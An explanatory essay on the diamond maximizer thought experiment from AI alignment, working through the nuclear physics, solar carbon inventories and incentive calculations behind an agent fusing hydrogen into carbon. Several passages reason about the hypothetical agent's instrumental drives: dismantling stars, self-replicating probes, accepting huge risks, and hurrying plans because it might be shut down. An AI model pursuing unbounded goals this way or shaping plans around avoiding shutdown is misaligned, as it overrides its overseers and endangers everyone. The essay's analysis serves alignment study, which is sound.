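# Making carbon by nuclear fusion: why a diamond maximizer's plans would leave the physics its goal is defined in

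## The diamond maximizer and the physics behind the example

A diamond maximizer is an imagined agent whose only final goal is to make as much diamond as physically possible. The example comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers intend. Yudkowsky (2015) posed it as an open problem in *Diamond maximizer*, an article for the online reference site Arbital. The problem is to describe a computer program that, run on an unrealistically large but finite computer, would create about as much diamond as an agent physically can. Nobody has written such a program.

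Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics seems to settle what diamond is, so the goal avoids the complexity of human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full. If nobody could write a diamond-maximizing program even with unlimited computing power, then that complexity cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left in a simplified version, where the agent need not reason about itself or about other agents like it, is ontology identification. This means tying a goal to the agent's model of the world when the designers cannot foresee what that model will contain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the article that he doubted diamond was much easier than the things people really care about.

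The example depends on the agent being a maximizer. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a later proposal, sketches how to train an AI that makes a great many diamonds, and a note added in December 2022 stresses that the plan does not aim at a maximizer. An AI trained this way might well stop once it had used up the carbon within easy reach. A maximizer would keep looking for more. Carbon makes up well under one per cent of ordinary matter, nearly all of which is hydrogen and helium, so an agent that could turn those two elements into carbon would increase its supply several hundredfold.

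Arbital's companion article, *Ontology identification problem*, assumes that conversion is possible. It considers whether an agent confined to pre-nuclear physics would be an actual diamond maximizer, meaning that "most mass in the universe will be turned into carbon and arranged into diamonds". Rearranging existing carbon could never achieve this. The agent would need transmutation, which changes one chemical element into another, and for hydrogen and helium that means nuclear fusion. No published text appears to work through the conversion. The closest is *But what if we actually want to maximize paperclips*, an essay on a better-known imaginary agent, which mentions fusion only as a hazard that would destroy planet-sized paperclips.

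### What counts as diamond

Yudkowsky's definition starts from the atom. Whatever the strong force holds together as a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, and it may have "any number of neutrons". The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded, by electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as it can, is the total "Minkowskian interval" that all carbon atoms spend in that condition. Written as a formula:

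$$U = \sum_i \int b_i(\tau_i)\, d\tau_i$$

The sum runs over every carbon atom that ever exists. $\tau_i$ is time measured along the history of atom $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 while that atom is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and 0 otherwise. We call $U$ the diamond count.

"Minkowskian interval" is a term from the theory of relativity. Clocks in relative motion disagree about how long a process lasts, so "the number of seconds this atom spent in a diamond" has no single value until someone says whose seconds. The interval removes the ambiguity. Take two events in the life of an atom in steady motion, separated by a time $\Delta t$ and a distance $\Delta x$. With $c$ for the speed of light, the interval between them corresponds to a proper time of

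$$\Delta\tau = \sqrt{\Delta t^2 - \Delta x^2/c^2}$$

This is the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show, and every observer calculates the same value for it. A diamond that flies at 60 per cent of the speed of light for ten years, as measured by clocks that stayed behind, counts for only eight years per atom. At the speeds of ordinary stars and planets, the correction is less than one part in a million.

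The utility multiplies number by duration, so one atom that stays in place for a billion years adds as much as a billion atoms that stay for one year. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives its agent a utility of the same form, the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts. An agent with such a utility can benefit from long preparations. If its diamonds will last a trillion years, it loses one millionth of the total by going a million years without any diamond, and almost any increase in the final quantity outweighs that loss. The formula also has no term for an atom's past, so a carbon atom fresh from a reactor counts as much as one that a dying star threw out before the Earth formed.

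The "exactly four" distinguishes diamond from graphite, the soft carbon of pencil leads, in which each atom bonds to three neighbours in a flat sheet. An early version of Yudkowsky's article had "three" instead of "four", so an agent built to it would have maximized graphite. The number was changed after a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked about it.

Even the corrected wording does not exactly match what people mean by "diamond". It excludes many atoms on a diamond's surface, which lack a neighbour on one side. It includes the central atom of neopentane, a gas whose molecules each have one carbon atom bonded to four others. It also includes BC8, a denser form of carbon that theorists predict at extreme pressure, in which every atom again has four neighbours. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California hope to grow BC8 one day (LLNL, 2024). These mismatches do little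 harm. Only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, so the agent would not choose it over diamond, and BC8 scores no better than diamond per atom. Yudkowsky leaves the finer points of "bound" to the reader, provided the definition has no unforeseen maximum at things people would not recognise as diamonds.

### Atoms, nuclei and isotopes

An atom has a small nucleus surrounded by a cloud of electrons. The nucleus consists of protons, which carry positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. It holds nearly all of the atom's mass, though the atom is tens of thousands of times wider. The number of protons determines which element the atom is: one for hydrogen, two for helium, six for carbon. A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, and it is the electrons that take part in chemical reactions.

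Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and most of the rest is carbon-13, which has seven. Carbon-14, which has eight, is radioactive and decays into nitrogen over thousands of years. The three isotopes have almost identical chemistry, and the clause "any number of neutrons" means that a bonded atom of any of them adds to the diamond count for as long as it remains carbon.

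Two of carbon's six electrons sit close to the nucleus. The other four can form covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons. In diamond, each atom shares one pair with each of four neighbours, which sit around it at the corners of a tetrahedron. This arrangement repeats throughout the crystal.

Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave every nucleus unchanged. This is true of burning coal and of squeezing graphite into diamond. No chemical process can turn hydrogen into carbon, so a maximizer limited to chemistry could use only the carbon it found.

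### Binding energy and fusion

Protons repel one another electrically, and a nucleus holds together only because the strong nuclear force overcomes the repulsion. The physicist Strassler explains that this force traps smaller particles called quarks tightly inside each proton and neutron, and binds the protons and neutrons, somewhat more loosely, into nuclei. The force reaches only about the width of a few protons.

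The binding energy of an object is the energy needed to pull it apart into its pieces. The same amount is released when the pieces join. Physicists state such energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a difference of one volt. The binding energy is 3.6 eV for the bond between two carbon atoms and 28.3 million eV for the nucleus of ordinary helium, which consists of two protons and two neutrons.

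Fusion joins light nuclei into a heavier one. It releases energy whenever the products have more binding energy than the ingredients. Most experimental fusion reactors aim to fuse deuterium (hydrogen with one neutron) with tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons). Deuterium has a binding energy of 2.2 million eV and tritium has 8.5 million, for a total of 10.7 million. The products are helium, which has 28.3 million, and a loose neutron, which has none. The difference of 17.6 million eV becomes the kinetic energy of the products. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) gives the rounded figure of 1.8×10⁷ eV.

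The same accounting shows why fusing hydrogen into carbon releases energy. Carbon-12 has a binding energy of about 92 million eV, or 7.7 million eV for each of its twelve protons and neutrons. Helium has 7.1 million eV per proton or neutron, and an ordinary hydrogen nucleus has no binding energy because it is a single proton. Fusing hydrogen into helium therefore releases most of the energy, and fusing helium into carbon releases the rest.

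Starting the reaction is harder. Two protons have to get close enough for the strong force to act, and their electrical repulsion creates an energy barrier of roughly a million electronvolts. Heat gives them the speed to approach each other. Temperature measures the energy of random motion, with one electronvolt corresponding to about 11,600 kelvin. Particles in a warm room have about a fortieth of an electronvolt each, and particles at the centre of the Sun, at some 15 million kelvin, have about 1,300, which is still far below a million. The Sun shines because a few particles move much faster than the rest, and because quantum mechanics lets a particle occasionally pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling.

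A crystal can't survive even 1,300 eV, which is more than 300 times the energy needed to break the bond between two carbon atoms. Matter at such temperatures is a plasma, in which collisions have torn most of the electrons away from the nuclei, and it contains no molecules or diamonds.

### The two energy scales

Here are the relevant energies side by side. All come from Carroll except the one for the Sun's centre, which follows from its temperature.

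| Process or limit | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Random motion at the centre of the Sun | about 1,300 |
| Fusion of deuterium with tritium | 18 million |
| Upper limit for nuclear reactions in the Sun | 100 million |
| Energy up to which accelerators have thoroughly tested known physics | 100 billion |

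A fusion reaction releases about five million times the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Assembling a carbon-12 nucleus from loose protons and neutrons releases 92 million eV, while fitting the completed atom into a diamond releases about 7 eV, since the atom has four bonds and shares each of them with a neighbour. The agent's goal rewards only the second step, which releases about one thirteen-millionth as much energy as the first.

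Physicists handle gaps of this size with effective theories, which are accurate within a stated range of energies or lengths and ignore finer detail. The energy above which an effective theory stops being reliable is its cutoff. Carroll describes how this works in quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. The physicist picks a cutoff, leaves out everything that happens above it, and adjusts the constants of the remaining theory to account for its effects. For processes well below the cutoff, the predictions are the same whichever value the physicist picked, and the corrections from unknown physics shrink as the energy falls further below it. Physicists can therefore tell from an effective theory of this kind where to trust it. They couldn't do this with Newton's theory of gravity. It fails where gravity is very strong, but nobody could have worked out from the theory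 itself whether to expect trouble there, at high speeds, or where gravity is very weak.

What Carroll calls the Core Theory covers the known particles and forces, together with gravity when it is not too strong. He puts its energy cutoff at 10¹¹ eV or higher, which is at least a thousand times the energy of nuclear reactions like those in the Sun. So the fusion in a diamond maximizer's plan is well within physics that people already understand, and anything speculative about it is engineering.

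Chemistry is an effective theory in a looser sense, and it fails at much lower energies. Carroll notes that, aside from nuclear reactions, everyday objects consist of electrons and roughly 254 kinds of stable nuclei, interacting through electromagnetism and gravity. A chemist can treat each nucleus as a heavy point of fixed charge and ignore its internal structure. This works as long as the energy per particle stays low. A bullet has plenty of energy in total, but so little per proton that it never transmutes what it hits. There is no sharp temperature at which chemistry fails, because fusion becomes steeply rarer at lower temperatures without ever quite stopping. At the centre of the Sun, though, a theory with permanent nuclei leaves out the fusion that powers the star.

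A capable agent would presumably switch between these descriptions as a human engineer does. Arbital describes a realistic diamond maximizer as having a multi-level map of the world, in which it would think in terms of atoms for chemistry and nuclear physics for nuclear engineering. The article says nobody had yet proposed a formal way to reason about probabilities with such a map.

The diamond count uses protons to identify which atoms are carbon, then adds up the time those atoms spend with four bonds. In a plasma, $b_i$ is zero for every nucleus, including the carbon nuclei that fusion has just made. The agent's goal is defined at the scale of chemical bonds, a few electronvolts each, but its best plan goes through nuclear reactions at millions of electronvolts, where no diamond can exist. This plan is an excursion, meaning a stretch that leaves the conditions in which the goal is defined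 because doing so serves the goal.

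## How much carbon could be made, and when making it pays

The Sun contains more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, and astronomers know its composition in more detail than that of any other star. It is therefore a good basis for estimating how much material a diamond maximizer would have. The Sun formed from about 71 per cent hydrogen, 27 per cent helium and 0.3 per cent carbon by mass.

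### What the Sun contains

Each element near the Sun's surface absorbs light at its own wavelengths and leaves dark lines in the spectrum. Astronomers build a computer model of the surface, calculate the spectrum it would produce, and adjust the amount of each element until the calculated lines match the observed ones. Helium leaves no usable lines in ordinary sunlight, so astronomers infer its abundance from sound waves that travel through the Sun's interior.

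They state the results on a logarithmic scale. With $N_X$ for the number of atoms of an element and $N_H$ for the number of hydrogen atoms in the same sample, the abundance is

$$A(X) = 12 + \log_{10}\frac{N_X}{N_H}$$

Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, recommend 8.47 for carbon and 8.70 for oxygen. These are each only 0.01 above the values in *The chemical make-up of the Sun* (2021), the earlier standard. An abundance of 8.47 means about three carbon atoms for every 10,000 hydrogen atoms. Since a carbon atom is some twelve times heavier, and hydrogen makes up 73.54 per cent of the mass at the surface, carbon's share of the mass is

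$$0.7354 \times 10^{8.47-12} \times \frac{12.011}{1.008} \approx 0.0026$$

or 0.26 per cent. A second recent inventory, by Bergemann, Lodders and Palme (2025), in *The Chemical Composition of the Sun*, has slightly more carbon and noticeably more oxygen. The table gives both as percentages of mass. The carbon and oxygen figures in the first two columns follow from Amarsi and Grevesse's abundances by the same arithmetic.

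| Element | Amarsi and Grevesse, surface today | Amarsi and Grevesse, at the Sun's birth | Bergemann and colleagues, surface today | Bergemann and colleagues, at the Sun's birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 73.5 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 70.6 |
| Helium | 25.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| Carbon | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Oxygen | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The Sun's surface composition differs from its original composition because helium and the heavier elements have slowly sunk over 4.6 billion years. The outer layer they sank from contains only about 2 per cent of the Sun's mass, so the original composition gives a better estimate of the carbon in the whole star.

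The two inventories differ most in how much they assume has sunk. Bergemann and colleagues correct the surface values for heavy elements upwards by roughly 23 per cent. Amarsi and Grevesse use about 9 per cent, because the surface has lost nearly all of its lithium. Lithium burns only in the hotter material below the outer layer, so something must be stirring material across that boundary, and stirring works against sinking. But Borexino, a detector in Italy, has counted neutrinos from reactions in the Sun's core that depend on carbon and nitrogen, and the count implies even more of the two elements than Bergemann and colleagues' figures do. Amarsi and Grevesse acknowledge the conflict but suspect that the models of the solar interior are at fault. The dispute changes the estimate of how much carbon the diamond maximizer starts with by about a fifth.

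The Sun's mass is 1.99×10³⁰ kg. At 0.27 to 0.33 per cent of that mass, its carbon comes to 5.5×10²⁷ to 6.6×10²⁷ kg, or 900 to 1,100 times the mass of the Earth. This is a slight overestimate, because reactions in the core have turned some of the original carbon into nitrogen.

The planets contain far less carbon than the Sun. All eight together weigh about 447 Earth masses, so even if they were pure carbon they would have no more than half as much as the Sun. Rocky planets are particularly poor in carbon because it forms solid ices only below about 200 kelvin, and most of it stayed in the gas while rock was condensing near the young Sun. Even the most primitive meteorites, whose other heavy elements closely match the Sun's, have only about a tenth as much carbon relative to those elements as the Sun does. The Earth's total is uncertain because much of its carbon may be in the core, but even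 if carbon made up one per cent of the planet's mass, that would be only a hundred-thousandth of the carbon in the Sun.

### Why so much hydrogen and helium is left

The proportions date from the first minutes after the Big Bang. Cooke (2024) gives a simple version of the calculation in *Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*. During the first second, collisions with lighter particles kept turning protons into neutrons and back. Neutrons are slightly heavier, so they became rarer than protons as the universe cooled. Expansion then thinned the particles out so much that the conversions nearly stopped, leaving about one neutron for every five protons.

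The neutrons could not stay bound to protons at first. The first step towards a larger nucleus is a deuteron, one proton bound to one neutron. There were more than a billion photons for every proton or neutron, and the most energetic photons broke deuterons apart as fast as they formed. The universe took about five minutes to cool enough for deuterons to survive, and in that time about 30 per cent of the neutrons decayed into protons. That left about one neutron for every seven protons.

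Nearly all the remaining neutrons ended up in helium-4, the most tightly bound of the light nuclei. Two neutrons and fourteen protons make one helium nucleus, with twelve protons left over as hydrogen, so helium accounts for four of the sixteen particles, or a quarter of the mass. Measurements agree well with this. *The LBT Yp Project V* (Yeh, Olive and colleagues, 2026) reports a helium fraction of 24.58 ± 0.13 per cent. The figure comes from gas clouds in galaxies where stars have made very little oxygen, so the gas is close to its original state.

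Stars have produced nearly all the carbon there is. Making it from helium takes three helium nuclei almost at once, which requires hot, dense helium. By the time the young universe had much helium, the gas was too cool and too thin. *Sensitivity of Carbon and Oxygen Yields to the Triple-Alpha Resonance* (2018) puts the typical abundance of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen after the Big Bang at around 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for lithium, which is itself scarce. Stars have so far converted only a percent or two of the available matter into anything heavier than helium.

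This history is also why fusion can release more energy than it uses. *Under an Iron Sky* (Barnes and Lewis, 2020) considers what would have happened if nuclear reactions had kept pace with the expansion until the universe cooled to a billion kelvin, instead of falling behind at ten billion. Almost all ordinary matter would have become iron, whose nuclei are among the most tightly bound. A diamond maximizer in that universe would have to make carbon by breaking iron apart, which takes more energy than it releases. In our universe, the expansion stopped the reactions early and left most of the fuel unburned.

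### From hydrogen and helium to carbon

Physicists measure atomic masses in units (u) of one-twelfth of a carbon-12 atom, so carbon-12 weighs exactly 12 u. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.007825 u and a helium-4 atom 4.002602 u. Twelve hydrogen atoms or three helium atoms have the right number of protons and neutrons for one atom of carbon-12:

$$12 \times 1.007825 = 12.0939\ \text{u} \;\rightarrow\; 12\ \text{u}$$

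$$3 \times 4.002602 = 12.0078\ \text{u} \;\rightarrow\; 12\ \text{u}$$

Hydrogen keeps 99.22 per cent of its mass when converted to carbon, and helium keeps 99.93 per cent; the rest is released as energy. With hydrogen, six of the twelve protons have to become neutrons, and each emits a positron, the electron's antiparticle, which destroys one electron. Six of the original twelve electrons remain, the number a carbon atom needs. The masses of whole atoms already include the electrons, so the figures above need no correction.

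The gain, $G$, is the mass of carbon after converting all the hydrogen and helium, divided by the mass of carbon before. If $X$, $Y$ and $C$ are the original mass fractions of hydrogen, helium and carbon,

$$G = \frac{0.9922\,X + 0.9993\,Y + C}{C}$$

The solar inventories give abundances but not this ratio, so the values here are this report's own calculations from their data. Amarsi and Grevesse's abundances give 380 for the Sun's surface composition and 360 for its birth composition. The uncertainty in carbon alone puts their surface value between about 350 and 420. The abundances from Bergemann and colleagues give 350 for the surface and 290 at birth. A gain of "roughly 400-fold" is therefore a fair round figure for the surface but somewhat high for the whole Sun. The examples below use 360.

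At that rate, converting the whole Sun would yield about 1.95×10³⁰ kg of carbon, or 327,000 Earth masses, up from about a thousand originally. Converting the oxygen and other heavy elements as well would add about one per cent. Oxygen is harder to convert because its nuclei have to be broken up.

The ratio of carbon that could be made to carbon already present is far higher for gas that has never been inside a star, approaching a million billion, because such gas has almost no carbon to begin with. This ratio exaggerates the difference, since the yield per kilogram is nearly the same as the Sun's. Wherever the agent finds hydrogen and helium, not just in the Sun, it can turn them into almost their full weight in carbon.

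### The limit set by baryon number

Protons and neutrons are the baryons that matter here. Fusion regroups them and can turn protons into neutrons, but their total number stays the same. More precisely, the number of baryons minus the number of antibaryons (their antimatter counterparts) stays the same. Physicists call this difference baryon number and have never observed it change in an experiment.

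Carbon-12 has twelve baryons, so $B$ baryons can make at most $B/12$ carbon-12 atoms. Carbon-11 would also count as carbon and needs only eleven baryons, but half of it decays into boron within about twenty minutes, too soon to add much to the diamond count. Carbon-13 is stable but needs thirteen baryons and counts no more than carbon-12. Carbon-12 is therefore the best isotope available, and helium fusion makes it.

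The Sun has about 1.2×10⁵⁷ baryons, enough for 10⁵⁶ atoms of carbon-12. For the universe as a whole, Yeh and colleagues find 6.12 baryons for every ten billion photons. Space contains about 411 photons of leftover Big Bang radiation per cubic centimetre, so there is about one baryon for every four cubic metres. Averaged over all of space, the most carbon anyone could make is about one atom per 48 cubic metres.

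Known physics leaves the agent one way to make new baryons. It can use energy to create a baryon together with an antibaryon, which leaves baryon number unchanged. The agent could use the baryon, provided it kept the antimatter well away from its diamonds. Antibaryons are useless to it, because an anticarbon nucleus has six antiprotons and the definition requires six protons. Creating each pair takes energy equivalent to the mass of two baryons, while fusing hydrogen into carbon releases less than 0.8 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. If the agent used all of that energy to make pairs, it would gain at most 0.4 per cent more carbon.

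Anything that raises the limit substantially is speculative. Dark matter outweighs ordinary matter about five to one, but nobody knows what it consists of or whether anything could turn it into baryons. If an agent could convert all of it into baryon–antibaryon pairs, the usable half would multiply the limit by between three and four. A process that changes baryon number could also raise the limit. The universe contains more matter than antimatter, for reasons that Cooke describes as not fully understood, and most proposed explanations involve such a process in the first moments after the Big Bang. One is theoretically possible at temperatures far above those of fusion, but nobody has a design for running it in bulk. Some theories also predict that protons eventually decay, which would lower baryon number and slowly destroy a diamond maximizer's carbon.

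### Whether the gain forces the agent's hand

A 360-fold gain looks large enough to force any diamond maximizer into fusion. Whether it does depends on what the agent has to give up in return, which may be very little. It can turn the existing carbon into diamond first and fuse the hydrogen and helium afterwards. Suppose it has $D$ carbon atoms, bonds them all into diamond at the start, and adds the fused carbon after a delay $t$. If only the time up to some horizon $T$ counts, the diamond counts with and without fusion are

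$$U_{\text{without}} = D\,T$$

$$U_{\text{with}} = D\,T + (G-1)\,D\,(T-t)$$

The second is larger whenever the fused carbon arrives before the horizon. A longer delay reduces the advantage but never turns it into a loss. The formula assumes all the fused carbon arrives at once, and a gradual supply completed by the same date would make the advantage larger.

Most of the carbon in the solar system is inside the Sun, mixed with several hundred times its weight of hydrogen and helium. An agent that wanted that carbon would also have to extract and sort the hydrogen and helium. It would then already have the fuel for fusion and would only have to decide what to do with it.

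The agent could also collect existing carbon from elsewhere, but to match one fully converted Sun, it would need the carbon of about 360 similar stars. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that collecting resources on that scale could take an advanced agent little effort. It would build one probe that copies itself using whatever material it finds, and the copies would collect the resources. An agent might well prefer this to fusion at first. But fusion would multiply the carbon it gets from each star the probes reach, because each star also has hydrogen and helium. Bostrom also points out that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry everything not yet collected out of reach. After that, the agent could get more carbon only by making it.

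Fusion requires machinery and energy, and some of the carbon the agent could have made into diamond may have to go into equipment. The simplest way to test how much this matters is to assume the worst case, in which the agent gives up all its existing diamond until the fused carbon is ready.

**A time horizon.** Under that assumption the agent chooses between $DT$ and $GD(T-t)$, and fusion wins if

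$$t < T\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

With $G = 360$ and a horizon of a million years, the agent could go without any diamond for 997,000 years and still get a higher total diamond count, summed over time, than if it left the hydrogen alone. If the conversion took 900,000 years, the total would be 36 times as high.

Yudkowsky's utility function has no end time, and there may be no physical one either. Tegmark (2014) observes in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that a fully specified goal for the whole future would seem to need a final moment at which to judge the arrangement of particles, and that it isn't clear such a moment exists. The diamond count avoids part of this problem by adding up how long diamonds exist. If diamonds could last forever, though, both plans would have infinite totals, and comparing them would require another rule. One natural rule is to choose the plan whose running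 total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. By that rule, fusion is the better plan however long the delay, as long as it is finite.

**Discounting.** An agent might instead value later diamond less than earlier diamond. The usual form is exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of anything at time $t$ by $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the discount rate. If the agent gives up its existing diamond while it waits, fusion is worth it when $G e^{-rt} > 1$, or

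$$t < \frac{\ln G}{r}$$

The longest acceptable wait is 589 years at a rate of one per cent a year, and 5.9 million years at one part in a million a year.

If the agent can keep its existing diamond in the meantime, fusion always adds something, but the amount can become extremely small. At the same discount rate of one per cent a year, carbon that arrives after 500 years more than triples the discounted total, while carbon that arrives after 1,000 years adds only 1.6 per cent. After 10,000 years, all the carbon from a converted Sun is worth less to the agent than a billionth of a gram of diamond today, so almost any loss would outweigh it. A discounting agent would therefore care a lot about how quickly fusion could be done, whereas an agent that didn't discount and had a long future could wait.

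Bostrom makes both points about resources in general. A very high discount rate discourages investment in new technology, but a modest one need not stop an agent from expanding, because it discounts the resources the agent will use along with the benefits it will get. An agent considering sending a probe a hundred million years from now discounts the resources needed for the probe by the same factor as what the probe will bring back. Likewise, once the equipment exists, fusing another batch of hydrogen in the distant future uses resources and brings benefits at nearly the same time, so the discounting largely cancels.

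**A risk of losing the diamond already made.** Suppose that the attempt at fusion has a probability $p$ of destroying everything, and otherwise multiplies the diamond by $G$. The delay is short enough to ignore. An agent that maximizes its expected total compares a certain $D$ with $(1-p)GD$, and takes the gamble if

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{G}$$

For $G = 360$ the threshold is 99.7 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, the expected result is still 3.6 times what the agent has now.

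Few people would accept such a bet with anything they valued. The agent accepts it only because its utility is proportional to the amount of diamond, which makes 360 diamonds 360 times as good as one. If each extra diamond mattered less than the one before, the agent would accept less risk. With a utility equal to the square root of the diamond count, for example, a 360-fold gain would be worth only 19 times as much, but the agent would still recklessly accept any risk up to about 95 per cent.

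A real plan would probably avoid such a bet. The agent could store its diamonds far from the fusion site, so that an accident would destroy only the equipment and fuel. With a trillion years ahead of it, the agent could also reasonably spend a million years on safety testing to lower the chance of disaster by even a few in a million.

The agent may also face a constant yearly risk that somebody will shut it down or that a rival will take its fuel. This risk lowers the value of fused carbon much as a discount rate does, since the agent gets the later benefits only if it survives. The agent then has a good reason to turn existing carbon into diamond early, because those crystals might outlast it, and to move on to fusion soon afterwards.

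### What would remove the incentive

So "forced" is too strong for diamond-making agents in general. It fits an agent with an uncapped goal, enough time, the necessary technology and no competing reason to leave the hydrogen alone. An agent that doesn't meet all of these conditions might not fuse the hydrogen.

If fused carbon can't be available before the deadline, it adds nothing to the total, and any carbon or energy used on the project is wasted. An agent with fifty years to make diamonds on Earth would do better to build more presses and collect more coal.

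Lack of capability has the same effect, at least for a while. Bostrom notes that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may find that expansion isn't worth the effort, and that an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. No existing reactor can turn hydrogen into carbon in useful amounts, so an AI limited to today's equipment would gain nothing by trying. It might still do some research, because for an agent with a long future, even a one per cent chance of a 360-fold gain would be worth several times its existing supply of carbon.

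Subtracting a penalty for side effects from the agent's diamond count could work too, but the penalty has to grow with the scale of the project. A fixed penalty for dismantling a star would hardly matter, since a star yields 10⁵⁶ carbon atoms, each of which may stay in a crystal for billions of years. The designers would need to penalize every hydrogen atom converted. Making one carbon atom takes twelve hydrogen atoms, so the agent has no reason to convert them once the penalty per hydrogen atom exceeds one-twelfth of the time it expects the carbon atom to spend in a diamond. If the agent finds a way to make diamonds last longer, a penalty that was large enough may become too small.

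Capping the amount of diamond in the goal is the most direct way to remove the incentive to make carbon by fusion. An agent whose goal is to make one tonne of diamond needs about 5×10²⁸ carbon atoms, which it could get from a tonne or two of coal. The Earth's atmosphere alone contains roughly 900 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly as carbon dioxide. This agent would have no use for carbon made by fusion, however capable it was and however long it had.

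Even so, a cap on diamond doesn't limit everything the agent does. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it may still be slightly unsure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it has no better use for its resources and loses nothing by acquiring more, it can go on checking indefinitely, though each test adds less certainty than the last. The one-tonne agent could keep reweighing its diamond in the same way. If it also had to keep the tonne intact forever, it might want guards, spare diamonds and a source of power, perhaps even hydrogen fusion reactors. It would run the reactors for energy, though, and would have no use for the carbon.

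## Fusing hydrogen into helium and helium into carbon

Most of the agent's raw material is hydrogen, so making carbon takes two stages. Four hydrogen nuclei become one helium nucleus, and three helium nuclei become one carbon nucleus. Hydrogen fusion is slow because it depends on a reaction that stays rare at any temperature. Helium fusion barely happens below about 100 million kelvin and speeds up sharply above that.

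### Hydrogen to helium

The Sun makes nearly all its helium through the proton–proton chain. The main branch has three steps:

1. Two protons collide and one of them turns into a neutron, which leaves a deuteron. The reaction also emits a positron and a neutrino, a particle that interacts so weakly that it nearly always escapes from the star.
2. The deuteron captures another proton and becomes helium-3, which has two protons and one neutron.
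3. Two helium-3 nuclei collide, form helium-4 and release two protons.

The first two steps must happen twice for every helium-4 nucleus. Six protons go in and two come out, so the chain uses up four. It releases 26.7 million electronvolts (MeV) for each helium-4 nucleus. Some helium-3 in the Sun takes a different route through beryllium-7, with the same end product and the same total energy.

The first step, in which two protons fuse into a deuteron, is by far the slowest. Colliding protons separate within about 10⁻²¹ seconds, and they form a deuteron only if one of them turns into a neutron in that time. Only the weak interaction can make this change, and it very rarely acts so fast. A proton at the centre of the Sun collides with others constantly but takes nearly ten billion years on average to fuse with one. The resulting deuteron captures another proton in about a second, because that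 reaction does not involve the weak interaction.

Hydrogen fusion becomes significant at several million kelvin, and the Sun's centre is at about 15 million. Extra heat helps less than one might expect. According to an approximate formula in lecture notes from Princeton University, the power that a gram of material gives off through the proton–proton chain is proportional to

$$X^2 \rho\, T_6^{-2/3}\, e^{-33.81/T_6^{1/3}}$$

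where $X$ is the mass fraction of hydrogen, $\rho$ the density and $T_6$ the temperature in millions of kelvin. The exponential reflects how often protons tunnel through their electrical barrier. Doubling the Sun's central temperature would make the chain about eleven times as fast at the same density, and even 100 million kelvin would make it only about 170 times as fast. Heat brings protons together more often, but it does little to help the weak interaction act during the encounter. Stars somewhat heavier than the Sun rely mostly on the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle, a faster route that the next section describes.

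### The gap at masses 5 and 8

Once a gas has plenty of helium-4, the particles available to add to a helium-4 nucleus to make a heavier one are mostly protons and other helium-4 nuclei, also known as alpha particles. Adding a proton gives lithium-5, which has five protons and neutrons, and adding an alpha particle gives beryllium-8, which has eight. Both fall apart almost at once, and no other nucleus with a total of five or eight protons and neutrons is stable either.

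Helium-4 has so much binding energy that most small groups of protons and neutrons that include it have less energy when the helium-4 is separate from the rest. Two separate helium-4 nuclei (alpha particles) have 0.092 MeV less energy than a beryllium-8 nucleus, so beryllium-8 splits back into them.

The way past both gaps is the triple-alpha process, in which three alpha particles become one carbon-12 nucleus. Swinburne University's *Triple Alpha Process* credits the physicist Edwin Salpeter with proposing it in 1952. A simultaneous collision of three particles would be far too rare. Instead, two of them combine briefly and the third arrives before they separate:

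$$^4\text{He} + {}^4\text{He} \rightleftharpoons {}^8\text{Be} \qquad (-0.092\ \text{MeV})$$

$$^8\text{Be} + {}^4\text{He} \rightleftharpoons {}^{12}\text{C}^* \qquad (-0.287\ \text{MeV})$$

$$^{12}\text{C}^* \rightarrow {}^{12}\text{C} + 2\gamma \qquad (+7.654\ \text{MeV})$$

The double arrows mark reactions that run in both directions. The asterisk marks an excited carbon nucleus, one with more than its minimum energy, and $\gamma$ is a gamma ray.

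The first reaction needs 0.092 MeV, which comes from the alpha particles' motion. At 100 million kelvin a typical particle has about a tenth of that, but a few have enough. Lecture notes from UCO/Lick, the University of California's observatories, give the beryllium-8 nucleus a lifetime of 9.7×10⁻¹⁷ seconds. That is tens of thousands of times longer than two alpha particles with the same energy would take to fly past each other. New beryllium-8 forms as quickly as the old breaks up, so a small amount is always present. In helium at 100 million kelvin and a density of 10,000 grams per cubic centimetre, there is about one beryllium-8 nucleus for every 15 billion alpha particles.

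A third alpha particle can then join the beryllium-8 to form carbon-12. This would still happen too rarely if carbon-12 did not have an excited state, called the Hoyle state, at about the right energy. The Hoyle state lies 7.654 MeV above carbon-12's lowest state, or ground state, and only 0.379 MeV above the energy of three separate alpha particles. A collision is much more likely to form a nucleus when its energy is close to that needed to reach such a state, an effect called resonance.

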